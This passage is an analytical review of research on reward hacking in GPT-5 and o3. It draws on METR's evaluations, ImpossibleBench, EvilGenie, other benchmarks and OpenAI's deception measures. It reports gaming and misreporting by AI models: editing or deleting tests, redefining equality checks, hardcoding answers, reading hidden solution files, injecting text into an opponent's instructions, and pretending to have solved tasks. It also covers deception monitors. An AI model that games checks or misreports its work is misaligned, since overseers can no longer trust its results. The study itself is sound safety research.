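METR raises the alternative that the model treats the tasks as a game in which exploits are fair play. The ten "no" answers are evidence against this for the graphics-chip task, since a model that thought the exploit was part of the challenge should have answered "yes". The weak effect of "do not cheat" is also evidence against it, because that instruction would normally settle the rules of a game. The game explanation fits better on the tasks where o3 considered its exploits acceptable. It could also explain the 14 runs about scientific research, because METR expected o3 to see that the scenario was contrived.

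An answer given afterwards doesn't show what determined the choice, though, because a model may recognize a cheat when asked about it without having considered the question while working. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, gives some evidence on this from newer models. It compares 552 pairs of runs that differ only in whether the agent received an extra "validity prompt". The share of runs with reward hacking fell only from 61% to 56% with the prompt. Among agents that hacked both with and without the prompt, it raised the share that explicitly recognized the shortcut as invalid from 9.7% to 26.5%.

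A third explanation overlaps with both of METR's. A later post on OpenAI's alignment blog uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that forms beliefs about its grader and adapts its behavior to what it thinks the grader rewards. Training checkpoints of several frontier models reason about the grader in this way without special prompting. A reward-seeking model could know that the user would object and still pursue the score. That would fit the o3 results and count as misalignment in METR's sense, but it doesn't require a hidden long-term aim. METR's experiments can't distinguish a model that is pursuing the score from one that is repeating a habit from training.

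### Tests with impossible tasks

METR hasn't published matching experiments for GPT-5, but other researchers have tested GPT-5 and o3 under the same conditions. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests in programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a task might ask for a function that returns 4 while one of its tests expects 5. The "one-off" version changes the expected result of a single test, while the "conflicting" version keeps the original test and adds another that contradicts it. A program that follows the instructions can't pass, so every pass counts as cheating and no one has to judge the model's intentions.

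They built 349 such tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. The models could read and edit the tests, but the prompt told them not to modify them. In the main experiments it also told them to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

| Conflicting tests | GPT-5 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, strict prompt | 54% | 49% |
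| SWE-bench, with an option to abort | 9% | 12% |
| LiveCodeBench, loose prompts | over 85% | over 85% |
| LiveCodeBench, strict prompt | 1% | 33% |

The five-point difference in the first row is small enough to be chance. The difference in the last row is much larger and favors GPT-5. Both models cheated on nearly all the LiveCodeBench tasks when the prompt only told them to implement the function and leave the tests alone. When the prompt told them to stop and report flawed tests, GPT-5 almost always complied, while o3 still cheated on a third of the tasks.

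This seems to conflict with METR's finding that instructions barely affected o3, but the instructions were different. METR told o3 what to avoid, whereas the strict prompt also told the models what to do when they couldn't succeed honestly. The option to abort similarly let a model end the task by requesting human help, and it cut GPT-5's cheating to about a sixth of its previous rate and o3's to about a quarter. METR's tasks generally have an honest solution, so a way out of an impossible task might help less there.

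GPT-5 and o3 also cheated in similar ways. Zhong and colleagues sorted the successful cheats into four types: editing the tests, redefining comparisons, keeping a hidden record so that the same input gives different results, and writing special code for particular tests. Each type made up more than 14% of each model's cheats, whereas Claude models mostly edited the tests. In one run, GPT-5 created an object that counted as equal to any piece of text, much like o3's trick with the equality check in METR's tests.

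A high cheating rate on *ImpossibleBench* doesn't imply a high rate on ordinary tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Neither set could be passed honestly, but the rate still depended heavily on the kind of task and the agent software.

### Tests where honest success is possible

*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with the tests left where the agent could read or edit them. GPT-5 wrote the expected answers into its program on one of the 145 problems with clear instructions and valid tests (0.7%). It did so on four of the nine ambiguous problems, where the tests rejected answers that the instructions allowed. Nine problems are too few for a reliable rate, but *ImpossibleBench* also found that GPT-5 cheats more when an honest solution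 would fail the tests. *EvilGenie* did not test o3, and it found no significant trend over time across the models it did test.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) compared o3 with gpt-5-codex, a coding version of GPT-5, in text-based games. The researchers planted opportunities to cheat in the agent's simulated file system, and their software recorded any use of them.

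| Planted opportunity | gpt-5-codex | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Read a hidden file with the solution | 23.6% | 29.1% |
| Exploit a bug in the game's code | 40% | 35% |
| Read the opponent's instructions | 26.5% | 0% |
| Insert text into the opponent's instructions | 2.9% | 0% |
| Average | 23.3% | 16.0% |

On average gpt-5-codex cheated more, but nearly all of the difference comes from reading the opponent's instructions. Without it, the averages are 22.2% and 21.4%. The definition of a hack is also strict, since opening the hidden file counts whatever the agent does with the contents. Roth and colleagues conclude that a model's tendency to hack in one setting does not predict its behavior in another.

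The studies differ on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. Roth and colleagues found that most models cheated more as the games became harder, whereas Zhong and colleagues found more cheating on the impossible versions of easier tasks. A likely reason is that a model has to understand a large software project's code before it can cheat, while the shortcut in the games stays equally easy. METR's long tasks could show either pattern, depending on how hard their loopholes are to find.

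### Reasoning training

GPT-5 and o3 are both reasoning models that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, and there is fairly good evidence that this kind of training increases cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) describes eight settings where a model can score well by doing something its user wouldn't want. In one, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording invalid sales. In another, a model has to summarize several articles, one of which is missing, and the scoring code accepts an invented summary. The others include programming problems with one wrong test, a customer-service job, and multiple-choice questions.

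All the frontier models the researchers tested cheated in most of the settings. On average, Grok 4 cheated most often and two Claude models least often, with GPT-5 and o3 in between. To isolate the effect of reasoning training, the researchers compared four pairs of open-weight models, each pair being a model before and after that training. The exploitation rate rose in every pair, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The smallest increase was in a pair whose first model had already learned from written reasoning. Averaged over the pairs, exploitation rose by 301% in the coding settings and by 43% in the others.

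*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found a larger gap between two DeepSeek models with the same base. DeepSeek-V3 took shortcuts in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The rest of their later training also differed, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap. Thaman tested o3 but not GPT-5. In one run, o3 found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them. When Thaman removed access to the file, o3 solved the task honestly. When a model cheats on a task it could do, as o3 did here, scoring the run as a failure understates its ability.

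None of these pairs includes an OpenAI model, so the comparisons help explain why both GPT-5 and o3 cheat but can't show which should cheat more. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also couldn't tell whether the models had learned particular exploits in training or a general style of reasoning that leads to them. All six models they tested at both low and high reasoning effort cheated more at the high setting, though the error bars overlapped for three of them. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's models.

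### Related measures of deception

In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI says it took steps to make gpt-5-thinking less likely to "deceive, cheat, or hack problems". It gave the model tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding without the necessary hardware or searching with a broken browser, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't finish. The system card then compares gpt-5-thinking with o3 on several measures of deception:

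| Measure of deception | gpt-5-thinking | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research's tests | about 4% | 8% |
| OpenAI's monitor, on typical conversations | about 2.1% | about 4.8% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 17% | 47% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 11% | 61% |
| Questions about a missing image | 9% | 87% |

The improvement is consistent, and it matches GPT-5's good response to the strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench*. The last three tests closely resemble the situations OpenAI trained on, so they are weaker evidence about unfamiliar tasks. The monitor's results come from conversations representative of real use, so they are better evidence about ordinary behavior. On OpenAI's validation data, 81% of the monitor's flags were correct, and it caught 84% of the deceptive conversations. Those error rates could explain a more than twofold difference between the models only if the monitor worked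 much better on one model's reasoning than on the other's.

However, deception differs from cheating. OpenAI defines deception as a response that misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions, so a model can cheat without deceiving anyone. For example, o3 often described its exploits openly in its output and code comments. Through a pilot with OpenAI, METR also checked some of o3's reasoning traces and found that they closely matched these descriptions. If GPT-5 had learned only to be more honest about what it does, its deception rate would fall while its cheating rate stayed the same.

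The tests also differ in the opportunities and incentives they give a model to misbehave. Most everyday conversations have no scoring code to exploit, and Apollo's scenarios often give the model a goal that conflicts with honesty. On RE-Bench, the model gets a real research problem and can read the code that will score it. Apollo expected GPT-5's deception-related failures, including sometimes deleting tests or pretending to have solved a task, to be comparable to those of other frontier models.

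### What can be compared

Comparisons between GPT-5 and o3 are fairest within a single benchmark, where the tasks, prompts and scoring are the same, but the ranking varies by benchmark. GPT-5 cheats much less than o3 on contest problems with a strict prompt, about as much on real software bugs, and slightly more in the text-based games, where the version tested was gpt-5-codex.

METR published no cheating rate for GPT-5, so its figures don't allow even this kind of comparison. Estimating one from another model's rate would be a mistake, because the overall rate depends on the mix of tasks. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max cheated in 14 of 385 runs, or 3.6%, which is five times o3's rate of 0.7% on HCAST. But o3 cheated in 30% of its RE-Bench runs, so raising RE-Bench's share of the runs from 1% to 10% would raise o3's overall rate from 1% to 3.6% without any change in its behavior.

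The figures also measure different things. OpenAI's figure of roughly 1% for o3 counts attempts, its 5 out of 24 counts successes, and METR's prompt experiment counts plans in the first response. METR's o3 percentages are for an earlier version than the one OpenAI released, although METR saw similar results with the released model. Results can differ greatly between versions of a model. In Apollo's tests, a "helpful-only" variant of gpt-5-thinking acted deceptively in 28% of runs, seven times the rate of the standard model. METR's ability to detect reward hacking also differed between the evaluations, since it could read some of GPT-5's reasoning traces during its tests but had only a limited check of o3's through OpenAI.

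For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR compared cheating rates across public models that it had run with the same agent software. A similar comparison of GPT-5 and o3 would also need to use the same prompts, because changing only the prompt cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1% on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks.
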